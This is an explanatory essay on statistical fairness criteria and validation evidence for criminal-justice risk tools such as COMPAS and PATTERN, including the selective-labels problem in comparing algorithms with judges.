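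A false positive rate can also fall because of a change that helps nobody. Suppose police began arresting another 100 people from Group A, each with a 10% risk of rearrest. The court would flag none of them, and 90 would not be rearrested. Group A's false positive rate would fall from 33% (20 of 60) to 13% (20 of 150), but only because 100 more people had been arrested.

The same reasoning weakens Northpointe's preferred measure, PPV. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) use bank loans to explain why. A bank might apply one standard to everyone and still see different repayment rates, because some groups contain more applicants who clear the standard easily. PPV is also an average over everyone above a cutoff, so it can differ between groups even when the cutoff and the estimates are fair.

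Corbett-Davies and Goel also think that calibration does not guarantee fairness. A bank that wanted to avoid minority customers could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If default rates within each neighbourhood were the same for every race, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still turn away creditworthy minority applicants in high-risk areas. A court tool could do similar harm by leaving out facts that distinguish low-risk people from their neighbours.

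Much therefore depends on the risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrest data can overstate the risk posed by minority defendants, and they favour using sex, and sometimes race, where that makes estimates more accurate. For instance, women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex can overstate women's risk.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects more broadly that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from what would best serve the decision-maker's interests. Kasy would rather study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. A court can apply one threshold to everyone and still leave a disadvantaged group worse off.

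### Hedden's coins

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) goes further than Corbett-Davies and Goel by removing the difference in base rates. Hedden lists eleven proposed statistical tests of fairness and asks whether a plainly fair predictor could fail them. In the example, each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. Using only this mark, the predictor reports the chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above half.

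Suppose the people are in two rooms of 20. In Room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance of heads and eight have a 12.5% chance. In Room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. Each room should produce ten heads on average, so the base rates are equal. Yet the expected false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B, and the expected false negative rate is 10% in Room A and 40% in Room B. Predictions of heads come true 75% of the time in Room A and 60% in Room B. The predictor passes only one of Hedden's eleven tests, calibration.

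The argument has three premises: this predictor is fair, it fails the other ten tests, and a fair predictor cannot fail a test that fairness requires. If all three hold, fairness requires none of the ten. Hedden allows that failing one of the tests may still be some evidence of bias. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

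Critics writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accept that the tests are not necessary for every system, but argue that the coin example does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that some of the tests may be necessary for those. One difference is that the coin's true chance is printed on it, while a defendant's risk has to be estimated, possibly from facts that are more informative for one group than for another. Hedden's argument also concerns predictions, and even if a prediction is fair, a court can use it unfairly.

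Other philosophers doubt that even calibration deserves special status. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people do not ordinarily regard a lack of calibration in hiring as unfair bias, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. Castro, in *Just Machines*, argues that neither calibration nor equal false positive rates is necessary or sufficient for fairness. On Castro's account, both measure only whether a rule is applied evenly, and an evenly applied rule can still be unjust. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for crimes that both groups commit equally often, a rule based on past arrests repeats that injustice even if a court applies it consistently.

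Whether a tool appears calibrated also depends on which groups are compared. Chouldechova mentions early findings that a tool for people under federal supervision appeared calibrated by race but not by gender. A score can therefore indicate the same risk for Black and white people while overstating the risk of women.

### The defence of error rates

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman offers the main argument for looking at errors. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she says that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score. Fairness is usually about what to do to that person, so a measure of belief is a poor measure of fairness. A judge might be right to believe that two defendants are equally risky and still need a further reason to jail them.

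Hellman argues that the important measure is the ratio of false positives to false negatives, rather than the false positive rate itself, because the ratio can show whether a system tends to err against one group and in favour of another. ProPublica's uncorrected counts contain 805 false positives and 532 false negatives for Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5, and 349 and 461 for white defendants, a ratio of about 0.8. Most errors about Black defendants overstated their risk, while most errors about white defendants understated it.

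Corbett-Davies and Goel's reasoning also suggests an answer to this. In the invented example above, Group A has 20 false positives and 10 false negatives, a ratio of 2, while Group B has 8 and 16, a ratio of 0.5. The ratios differ even though the court applied one threshold to accurate estimates and weighed the two kinds of error identically. An unequal ratio therefore does not prove that anyone cared less about mistakes in one group.

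That reply does not refute Hellman, who claims only that an unequal ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness and does not itself make a system unfair. This is close to Hedden's concession about evidence, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both positions would justify investigating COMPAS after ProPublica's findings, but neither would justify judging its fairness by the error rates alone. Hellman adds that more accurate tools would reduce the problem, and that designers avoid using race to improve accuracy because they wrongly assume the law always forbids it.

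### Whether fairness costs safety

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that a common objection to fairness adjustments confuses arrests with crimes. The objection is that these adjustments make predictions less accurate, so courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes.

They trained models on the Broward data and then adjusted them until Black and other defendants received low-risk ratings at about the same rate. Accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. When they checked the predictions against arrests over two years, the number of Black defendants wrongly rated high risk dropped from 63 to 2, while the number wrongly rated low risk rose from 107 to 250. That increase is usually interpreted as harm the public must accept in exchange for fairness.

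Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute that reading. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests well will exaggerate the difference in offending. An adjustment that makes the model worse at predicting arrests might not make it worse at predicting crime, and might even make it better. They also cite Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate solutions, some with smaller disparities than others.

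They are right that lower accuracy on arrests does not prove a loss of safety. They go further and suggest that the adjusted model predicts offending better, but this is untested because, as they acknowledge, no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. Giving each group the same share of low-risk ratings would be a suitable correction if the groups offended at about the same rate, but it could overcorrect if they did not. Arrest records alone cannot show whether the rates are similar.

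### What a proof adds to a validation study

A single test cannot establish that a tool is fair, because a tool that passes one fairness test will usually fail another when base rates differ between groups. Researchers who report only one measure take a side in the dispute, even if they do not mean to. Chouldechova's equation lets anyone who has the base rate, the PPV and the false negative rate calculate the false positive rate that a vendor left out.

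The proofs take the recorded outcomes as given, so Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies equally to accurate records and to records that biased policing has distorted. If Black and white residents offended at the same rate but police arrested them at different rates, the exception for equal base rates would apply to predictions of offending, but the fairness measures would still conflict for predictions of arrest.

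The risk level at which a court should flag someone depends heavily on how much worse one error is than the other, which algebra cannot determine either. In Reich and Vijaykumar's model, if missing a future arrest is c times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, the court should flag everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + c). Chouldechova cites estimates of c from 2.6 to more than 15. At 2.6 the cutoff is a 28% risk, and at 15 it is about 6%. On the corrected figures, 22% of white defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk had a new arrest, so a court that accepted the higher estimate would have flagged most of them too.

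## Validation studies: how well the scores predict, and predict what

However a court weighs one kind of error against the other, it needs scores that predict what people will do. Some of the fullest public evidence concerns PATTERN, which the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to estimate whether people will reoffend after release. The First Step Act requires the Justice Department to validate its risk assessment system every year and publish the results.

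### From release records to an AUC

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The institute, which is the Justice Department's research agency, hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to do the work. After excluding anyone whom another authority was waiting to detain and anyone known to have died within three years, they had 42,717 people. They then dropped 2,424 whose files lacked a classification form that PATTERN relies on, most of whom had been admitted before September 2006. That left 35,136 men and 5,157 women.

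Nobody in this group had a PATTERN score on release, because the bureau only began using the tool in January 2020. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards from prison records. PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, and for new offences in general and violent ones. On the men's general scale, a 28-year-old with eight criminal history points (a federal measure of past sentences), a high school diploma, no drug problem and no disciplinary record gets

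28 (age) + 24 (criminal history) − 2 (diploma) − 6 (no drug problem) = 44

which is medium risk. Completing three prison programmes would take off 6 points and make him low risk. So would his thirtieth birthday, which takes off 7. The difference matters because eligible people rated minimum or low risk on both scales can earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days, while others earn 10.

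The outcome for the general scale was any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years. Arrests for traffic offences did not count, except those for drunk driving. The study's counts for men follow.

| Last risk level before release | New arrest or return | Neither | Share with the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 346 | 3,240 | 9.6% |
| Low | 4,617 | 10,067 | 31.4% |
| Medium | 5,053 | 3,529 | 58.9% |
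| High | 6,420 | 1,864 | 77.5% |

To get an AUC from this table, pair each of the 16,436 men who had the event with each of the 18,700 who did not. Of the 307.4 million pairs, the man with the event had the higher risk level in 190.3 million, and the two men had the same level in 77.4 million. Counting each tie as half gives

(190.3 + 38.7) ÷ 307.4 = 0.745

The researchers used the full points scale, which breaks many ties, and got an AUC of 0.775. Across the four scales, the AUCs for three-year outcomes ranged from 0.745 to 0.776.

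Those figures use each person's last score before release. The first score after arrival was less accurate, with an AUC of 0.739 on the men's general scale. Earlier scores matter too, because people earn credits throughout their sentence.

An AUC also depends on the people in the sample. On the men's general scale it was 0.799 for white men and 0.753 for Black men, although everyone gets points from the same table. One likely reason is that white men's scores were more spread out, and people who differ more are easier to rank. The wider spread was partly due to age, since 29% of the white men were over 50, compared with 12% of the Black men.

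A scale can have a good AUC and still perform poorly at the cutoff officials use. The women's violence scale had an AUC of 0.745, but only 285 of the 5,157 women had a new arrest for violence. Of the women rated medium or high risk, 18% had such an arrest. The scale had rated 76% of the 285 women arrested for violence as minimum or low risk.

### What reviews of many studies report

Tools used by courts tend to have lower AUCs than PATTERN. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the two main reviews. Desmarais and colleagues (2021) examined studies of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Fazel and colleagues (2022) examined nine sentencing tools and found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. Among studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so small samples probably produced some of the extremes. An older analysis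 of 68 studies in thirteen countries, also led by Fazel, found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences.

Fazel and colleagues also found that very few studies report calibration. Without that information, a court that adopts a tool from a place with more arrests cannot tell whether the tool overstates everyone's risk.

Local studies could fill the gap, but they are limited by the quality of local records. Severson and colleagues had to leave out about four-fifths of their potential PSA cases in New Mexico because of problems with the records.

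### An AUC of 0.65 and one defendant

An AUC of 0.65 is typical of the lower end of the range for pretrial tools. AUC measures how well a tool ranks pairs of people, but a judge sees one person with one score and wants to know how much that score should change their estimate of the person's risk.

The table below gives a rough answer for a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 250 of whom are arrested again. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread among people who are arrested again and people who are not.

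| | Share with a new arrest, AUC 0.65 | Share with a new arrest, AUC 0.775 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people with the lowest scores | 13% | 5% |
| 600 people in the middle | 24% | 21% |
| 200 people with the highest scores | 41% | 56% |

Without a score, a judge's best estimate of each person's chance of a new arrest is 25%. A score with an AUC of 0.65 barely changes that estimate for most people, though people in the top fifth of scores are about three times as likely to have a new arrest as people in the bottom fifth. If a court detained the 200 highest-scoring people out of 1,000, about 119 of them would not have had a new arrest, and about 169 of the 250 people with new arrests would still go free.

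The National Institute of Justice classes an AUC of 0.639 or more as "moderate" and 0.714 or more as "strong". These labels compare a tool with other tools, so a court can't infer from them whether the prediction is good enough to justify jail.

### Who does the validating

People who build a tool often publish the evidence that it works. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, compared developers' studies of violence risk tools with studies by independent researchers. The developers reported odds ratios about twice as high. The odds ratio here is the odds that a tool flagged someone who became violent, divided by the odds that it flagged someone who did not.

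Another possible explanation, besides bias, is that developers get better results because they follow the scoring instructions more faithfully. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who developed a well-known violence risk tool, argued this in *Allegiance or Fidelity?* (2010), a reply to an earlier finding of this kind. It could well be true of tools that require an interview or clinical judgement, but it matters less for tools that a computer scores from records. Even where it is true, the independent figures are a better guide for a court deciding whether to buy the tool, because the court's own staff will do the scoring.

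PATTERN's accuracy was only slightly lower under outside review. Its developers reported AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80 for the first version, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives 0.75 to 0.79 for a corrected version. The drop is weak evidence about the developers' honesty, because the tool and some of the test data changed as well as the reviewers.

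External validations also vary in how independent they are. Labrecque and colleagues describe their 2025 journal article as the first external validation of PATTERN. The Justice Department pays two of the three authors, Labrecque and Hester, to review the tool, and both helped produce the corrected version. They were independent of the original developers, though, and their findings show the value of that independence.

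### The errors in PATTERN

Congress gave the Justice Department 210 days to develop and release a risk assessment system, and a government shutdown used up part of that time. The developers released PATTERN in July 2019, and the bureau began using a revised version, 1.2, in January 2020. When Hester and Labrecque examined the data and code later that year, they found that the model did not match its published description.

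Some of the mistakes were in the published points tables. The table for the women's violence scale, for example, gave up to 20 points for criminal history when the correct maximum was 10. Other mistakes affected the model itself. The developers had used people's age at release, but staff score people on their age at assessment, which can be years earlier. They had also counted people who took part in a programme as having completed it, and counted each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate work programme.

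Hester and Labrecque refitted the model with corrected variables, and 37 of the 60 possible item weights changed. They then applied a provisional new version to everyone in the bureau's custody on 28 November 2020. About 11% of men and 10% of women moved to a different risk level. The change moved 5,130 men across the line between low and medium risk, which affects how fast a person earns credit towards release. Of these, 2,793 moved from medium to low risk.

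The errors did not show up in the AUC. The developers reported 0.77 to 0.79 for version 1.2, which looked excellent, and the corrected version did about as well. Because an AUC averages over millions of pairs, a tool can rank a large population well while placing thousands of people in the wrong category. The reviewers found the errors only by comparing the code with the documentation, which was possible because the department had provided both.

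### Different errors for different groups

The corrected version, 1.3, came into use in spring 2022. As in earlier versions, the same score corresponds to different likelihoods of the event for different racial groups. The latest review estimated, in percentage points, how much more or less likely each group was to have the event than white people with the same score.

| Compared with white people with the same score | Men, any new offence | Women, any new offence | Men, violence |
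|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9 | −2.1 |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4 |

A minus sign means PATTERN overstates a group's risk relative to white people's. The figure for Asian women and the violence figures for Asian and Native American men could be due to chance, but most of the others could not. The overstatement for Black men and women on the general scales had grown since the previous review.

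In Broward County, by contrast, Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS rating had similar arrest rates, and the dispute was about error rates. PATTERN's general scale for men does worse for Black men on both measures. Among men rated medium or high risk, 66% of Black men and 72% of white men had the event the scale predicts. Among men who did not have the event, 41% of Black men and 19% of white men had been rated medium or high risk. Unequal base rates make some difference in error rates hard to avoid, but they don't explain why the same score means a lower risk for Black men than for white men.

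The law requires the department to reduce such disparities "to the greatest extent possible". In 2022 the attorney general changed the cutoffs between risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact without changing what each score means. The bureau is also exploring whether it could train PATTERN on new convictions instead of new arrests. A separate scale for each racial group, like those PATTERN already has for men and women, would be a more direct remedy, but it would require the government to use race openly in deciding how fast people earn release.

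The newest review dates from August 2024, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report says the department has met its duty to validate the tool annually. That is a generous reading, because the last two reviews each came more than a year after the one before. The Federal Bureau of Prisons dates the four reviews to January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024.

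The delay matters because all four reviews cover people released before PATTERN affected anybody's sentence. The next review was due to cover releases from October 2019 to September 2020, which would include the first people whom staff had scored in practice. Those scores may differ from reconstructed ones because, for instance, the bureau counts people on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as taking part, while the validated version does not. GAO also found that staff completed only about 75% of initial risk assessments on time for people who arrived between June 2022 and March 2024.

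### Michigan's 30%

PATTERN has faults, but its weights, counts and error rates are published. Michigan's prison system gave only one figure when it announced a new tool. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state planned to start a pilot at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. Officials said the new system could predict future violence about 30% more accurately, but their announcement did not explain how they had calculated the figure.

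Michigan's tool estimates the risk of violence inside prison, not of offending after release. It will help set a man's security level, which determines how freely he can move and which classes and jobs he can take. The state developed it with Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for prison and probation agencies. The tool uses continuously updated data, whereas the current system relies on information that staff collect at scheduled reviews. *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (Knutsson, 2026) describes it as a rules-based algorithm, although several headlines called it AI. Recidiviz told Knutsson that it does not use AI to classify prisoners.

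"30% more accurate" could mean different things. Suppose the current system has an AUC of 0.60. A 30% increase would bring it to 0.78, slightly better than PATTERN's best scale. But an AUC of 0.50 is equivalent to guessing, so the state might have counted only the improvement over 0.50. In that case, the 0.10 improvement would grow by 30%, giving an AUC of just 0.63. The figure could also refer to the share of violent incidents that the tool predicts, or the share of its warnings that come true. Both measures require a stated cutoff, and a tool can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

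Cartwright lists other questions that the announcement doesn't answer, including what information the tool uses, whether staff can override it and how the state will check for bias. The state says it will use the pilot to measure how well the tool works before deciding whether to expand it. This will be difficult to measure because a man moved to higher security on the basis of the tool's prediction has fewer chances to attack anyone. If he then does nothing violent, no one can tell from his record whether the prediction was wrong or the extra security worked.

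### What an arrest measures

Almost all of these studies use arrests as a stand-in for crime. If every offender had the same chance of arrest, arrest records would understate crime but would still rank people correctly. The records are misleading when the chance of arrest differs between groups.

Suppose 40% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence. Police arrest 50% of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second, so the arrest rates are 20% and 16%. A tool trained on these arrest records would rate people in the first neighbourhood as riskier. A validation study would confirm the ratings because it would use the same kind of records.

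The size of the problem depends on the offence. Police usually learn of killings wherever they happen. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so arrests depend heavily on where officers search and whom they stop. Many researchers therefore treat arrests for violence as the more trustworthy outcome.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They used police records of violent incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016 to compare how often Black and white offenders were arrested. The size of the racial gap depended on the characteristics of the crime, and in some circumstances the gap reversed. Arrest rates also varied widely between places and types of offence. Restricting a study to violence therefore does not remove the problem, and no single correction for race would work everywhere. The data are also limited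 to incidents that police knew about.

On PATTERN's general scales, Black men have fewer new arrests than white men with the same score. If police also arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, the difference in offending is larger than the difference in arrests, and PATTERN overstates Black men's risk by more than the review estimates. On the violence scale, Black men have more arrests than their scores predict, and the same policing bias could explain some or all of that gap.

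Training the tool on convictions would exclude arrests that prosecutors drop or courts reject. But people must come to the attention of the police before they can be convicted, so convictions would still reflect where officers look. They would also add the effects of charging decisions and plea bargains. GAO reports that it is too soon to tell whether researchers will be able to collect the data.

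### Whether COMPAS measures more than youth

Even if arrests were a perfect record of crime, a score might predict them mostly by identifying young people, who are arrested more often. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston 2026) proposes a test for this. In psychology, a measure has discriminant validity if it does not simply capture something other than what it was meant to measure. A questionnaire for depression, for example, should identify depression better than anxiety. Applied to COMPAS, the test checks whether the score predicts a new arrest better than it predicts that the defendant is under 25.

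The test has three steps:

1. Using a separate part of the data, convert the COMPAS scores into two sets of probabilities, one for a new arrest within two years and one for being under 25.
2. For each remaining defendant, measure how far each probability was from the truth.
3. Check whether the errors for arrest are smaller than the errors for age by more than chance would explain.

COMPAS did not pass the test on the Broward County data. The p-value was about 1, so the test gave no evidence that the score predicts arrest better than it predicts youth. Coston says the result casts doubt on COMPAS but is inconclusive, because the test guards against wrongly passing a tool but can wrongly fail one.

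The comparison also calls for caution because rarer traits tend to produce smaller squared errors, even when a score contains no information. About a fifth of the defendants were under 25, so giving every defendant a 20% chance of being young would produce an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. About 45% had a new arrest in the uncorrected file, so giving everyone a 45% chance of arrest would produce an error of 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.25. Coston's first step is meant to prevent differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but it does not remove this distortion. To pass, COMPAS would have needed to predict arrests far better than any tool in the reviews does.

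The AUCs allow a fairer comparison because they do not depend on how common each outcome is. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 for a new arrest and 0.69 for being under 25, so it separates younger from older defendants almost as well as it separates those who were arrested again from the rest. Age therefore has a large influence on the score. That alone does not make the score invalid, since young people are arrested more often. The earlier analysis by Flores and colleagues, which adjusted for age and sex, suggests that the score adds predictive information beyond age, which is the more important test.

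Coston also tested whether COMPAS predicts arrest better than it predicts that a defendant is Black. Here the base rates are close, since about half of the defendants were Black, so the result is more informative. Because Coston ran two tests, the threshold for passing was 0.025, and COMPAS narrowly missed it with a p-value of 0.0255. It might well have passed with a slightly larger sample, but Coston points out that passing would not have shown much, because a tool can predict arrests better than it predicts race even when arrests are a poor measure of crime.

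## Missing outcomes: comparing scores with judges when the detained are never tested

A validation study has no outcomes for people whom judges kept in jail until trial, a problem known as selective labels. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

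Suppose judges see 1,000 defendants and release 700, of whom 140 have a new arrest. The arrest rate among released people is 20%. If the judges had released everyone, the other 300 might have had no arrests at all, or every one of them might have had one:

lowest possible rate: 140 ÷ 1,000 = 14%

highest possible rate: (140 + 300) ÷ 1,000 = 44%

A bigger sample would not help. With 100,000 defendants in the same proportions, the range would still be 14% to 44%.

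The tool's own results become just as uncertain. Say it rated 400 of the 1,000 high risk, and judges released 200 of them, 70 of whom were arrested again. A validation study would report that 35% of people rated high risk were arrested again. If all 400 had been released, the figure could have been anywhere from 17.5% (70 of 400) to 67.5% (270 of 400).

### Borrowing outcomes from similar people

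The obvious way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same record or score. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac made this assumption in a simulation of Virginia's sentencing tool, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. They estimated that always following the tool's advice to divert people from prison would have reduced incarceration and slightly increased reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the simulation tentative, because this method works only if judges did not act on anything missing from the data.

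Suppose 100 defendants have files that look identical. The judge releases 60, and 12 of them (20%) are arrested again. The judge detains the other 40 after hearing in court that they had threatened a witness, a fact that nobody entered in the database. If half of those 40 would have been arrested again, releasing everyone would have led to 12 + 20 = 32 arrests. A researcher who assumes the same 20% rate for the 40 detained will predict only 20 arrests, and a tool that recommends releasing all 100 will look safer than it is.

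The borrowed rate could also be too high, if the judge misread nervous but harmless people as dangerous. If the judge detained the 40 because of their demeanour, and demeanour was unrelated to risk, the rate would be about right. We cannot tell from the recorded facts which of these happened.

Developers face the same problem when they build a tool. A model trained only on released people can wrongly predict that defendants with long records rarely miss court, because judges released only the most reliable of them.

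### Starting from lenient judges

When a judge jailed someone the tool would have released, the outcome is missing, but court records show what happened when a judge released someone the tool would have detained. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses this second kind of disagreement in a method called contraction.

The method needs a court where chance largely determines which judge hears a case. In New York City, the judge on duty hears whatever cases come in, so judges who work the same courtroom and shift see similar defendants over time. Some of those judges release more people than others. The comparison then takes four steps:

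1. Rank the judges by how many people they release, comparing only those who see similar cases.
2. Use a model trained on other cases to predict the risk of each person whom the lenient judges released.
3. Remove the riskiest of these people from the released group, as though a court had detained them, until the detention rate matches that of the stricter judges.
4. Count the missed court dates among those who remain, and compare the total with the stricter judges' actual record.

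For example, suppose lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 miss court. Stricter judges release 800 of a similar 1,000, and 150 miss court. By detaining 100 more people, the stricter judges prevent 30 missed dates. The researcher then takes the lenient judges' 900 and removes the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If 55 of those 100 missed court, the remaining 800 account for 125 missed dates. That is 17% fewer than under the stricter judges, with the same number of people in jail. The researcher knows all of these outcomes because the lenient judges released all 900 defendants.

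The comparison assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at using information outside the file. If the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden danger, the 900 would be a safer group than the stricter judges could have picked, and the model would get credit for the judges' skill. Contraction also cannot test the release of people whom even lenient judges jail. Where the law forbids release for certain charges, there are no outcomes for defendants facing those charges.

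### The New York simulation

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The data began with 1,460,462 New York City arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes how the number fell to 758,027, mainly because cases were excluded if they ended at the first hearing or never required a decision about release.

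Kleinberg and colleagues trained a gradient boosted trees model, which builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They compared its predictions with judges' decisions. Judges released a smaller share of defendants as predicted risk rose, but they treated the riskiest defendants much like those of more moderate risk. The additional people detained by stricter judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the next-riskiest defendants.

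The current charge seems to explain many of the judges' errors. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The team trained a second model to imitate the judges rather than predict outcomes. Releasing people according to this model led to better results than the judges' decisions, which suggests that judges would do better if they applied their own habits more consistently.

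The study's most quoted results come from a simulation in which the model decides every case. The model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A court has to choose between these gains. For example, a court that detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants and has 100 failures among those it releases could, at best, have about 75 failures with 300 people still in jail, or 100 failures with about 174 in jail. In the simulation, the model could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

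The outcome was mainly failure to appear in court, so "crime" is a misleading word for it. The 24.7% figure is not the share of robberies or assaults that an algorithm would prevent.

These figures are also less secure than the contraction results, because achieving the gains would mean releasing some people whom judges jailed. For many of them, the team could use the records of similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. No such records existed for the kinds of defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, so the team tried a range of assumptions about how much unrecorded information had influenced the decision to jail them. This is one reason the results are reported as "up to" a given figure.

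### What else judges may want

A judge may recognize that a defendant is risky but still release them because they have a job to keep or children at home, and the judge thinks detention would do too much damage. A researcher who evaluates decisions only by risk would count this release as a mistake, even though reducing risk was only one of the judge's goals. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

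Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law limits what judges may consider. New York's judges were supposed to decide bail based on what the defendant would do if released, without weighing punishment and deterrence as a sentencing judge does. The researchers also checked whether judges' concern for defendants' jobs or marriages could explain the model's gains, and found that the gains remained. In their simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, so the model was not reducing missed court dates by releasing more violent people.

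Those answers cover only the aims that the team thought of and could measure. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) investigates what researchers can conclude with weaker assumptions. Rambachan objects that the 2018 study pools all the judges and therefore has to assume that they share the same aims, that these aims do not vary with the defendant, and that every judge has equally good private information.

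Without assumptions, no decision can count as a mistake. If a judge may care about every recorded fact for its own sake, some set of preferences will justify any pattern of releases. If detained people might have done anything, we can always suppose the judge knew that each of them would have fled. Rambachan shows that a test for mistakes must limit both which facts may affect the judge's aims and how risky the detained people could have been.

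### Catching a judge in a misranking

The test relies on the fact that if a judge consistently detains everyone whose risk is above some level, the people detained must be at least as risky on average as the people released. This holds whatever the level is and whatever private information the judge has. It also holds when the two groups have different records, provided the judge has no separate reason to treat them differently.

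Lenient judges supply the limit on detained people's risk. Here is an invented case, in which all the defendants are of the same race and age group:

- **Low predicted risk:** Lenient judges release 95 of every 100 such people, and 9 miss court. Even if the other 5 would all have missed it, the total could not exceed 14. A stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 6 miss court. At most 8 of the 20 whom this judge detained would therefore have missed court, or 40%.
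- **High predicted risk:** The same judge releases 50 of 100 people, and 25 miss court, or 50%.

The judge has released people with a 50% failure rate while detaining others whose rate could not have been above 40%. Detaining some of the first group and releasing the same number from the second would reduce missed court dates without increasing detention. No threshold or private information could justify the original choices, so Rambachan counts this as a systematic prediction mistake.

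Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, 243,118 in total. They repeated it under different assumptions about which facts could affect a judge's aims, and corrected for the possibility that some judges would fail by chance.

| Facts that may affect the judge's aims | Judges who made systematic mistakes |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race | 6 of 25 (24%) |
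| Race and age group | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 8 of 25 (32%) |

This is the source of the finding that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. "At least" is justified for these 25 judges because the test detects only errors too large for the permitted aims to explain. It may not hold for the other 240 judges in the sample, who heard fewer cases.

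The choice of outcome matters more than the table suggests. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as failure, the share of judges making mistakes rose to at least 64%. When they let judges weigh missed court dates, violent arrests and other arrests separately, the share returned to at least 20%. Much of the apparent error under a single definition of failure could reflect judges caring more about violence than about missed hearings.

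Where the estimates were precise enough to tell, the judges distinguished too little between people at low and high risk. The largest violations all involved people in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. The test found no violations in the middle of the range.

A judge who predicts risk well could still fail the test because of an aim the data do not record. Suppose a judge is reluctant to jail single parents, and single parents also miss more court dates because they cannot find childcare. The data do not record who is a single parent, so the judge would appear to misread a risk that he or she had knowingly accepted. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that a failed test could mean either that the judge predicts badly or that the researchers have misdescribed the judge's aims.

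### Whom to replace, and with what

This pattern suggests using an algorithm only at the two ends of the risk range, where the error-prone judges made their mistakes. In a 2022 draft of the paper, Rambachan estimated what would happen if a statistical rule replaced those judges in only these cases. He measured outcomes by combining missed court dates with the amount of detention, and took the worst case consistent with the missing data. On that measure, the rule did at least as well as the judges, and up to 20% better. Replacing these judges in every case had mixed results, with outcomes up to 25% worse under some assumptions about how bad unnecessary detention is. Judges may have useful information about people in the middle of the range that isn't in the records.

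This complicates the 2018 simulation, which gave the model every case. The simulation also assumed that courts would follow the model's recommendations. Rambachan and Ludwig make the same assumption and describe it as a thought exercise, since the judge would still have the final say. In practice, judges often override recommendations. If they do so mainly for very high-risk defendants with trivial charges, or low-risk defendants with frightening ones, they will lose most of the benefit, because the model and judges differ most in those cases.

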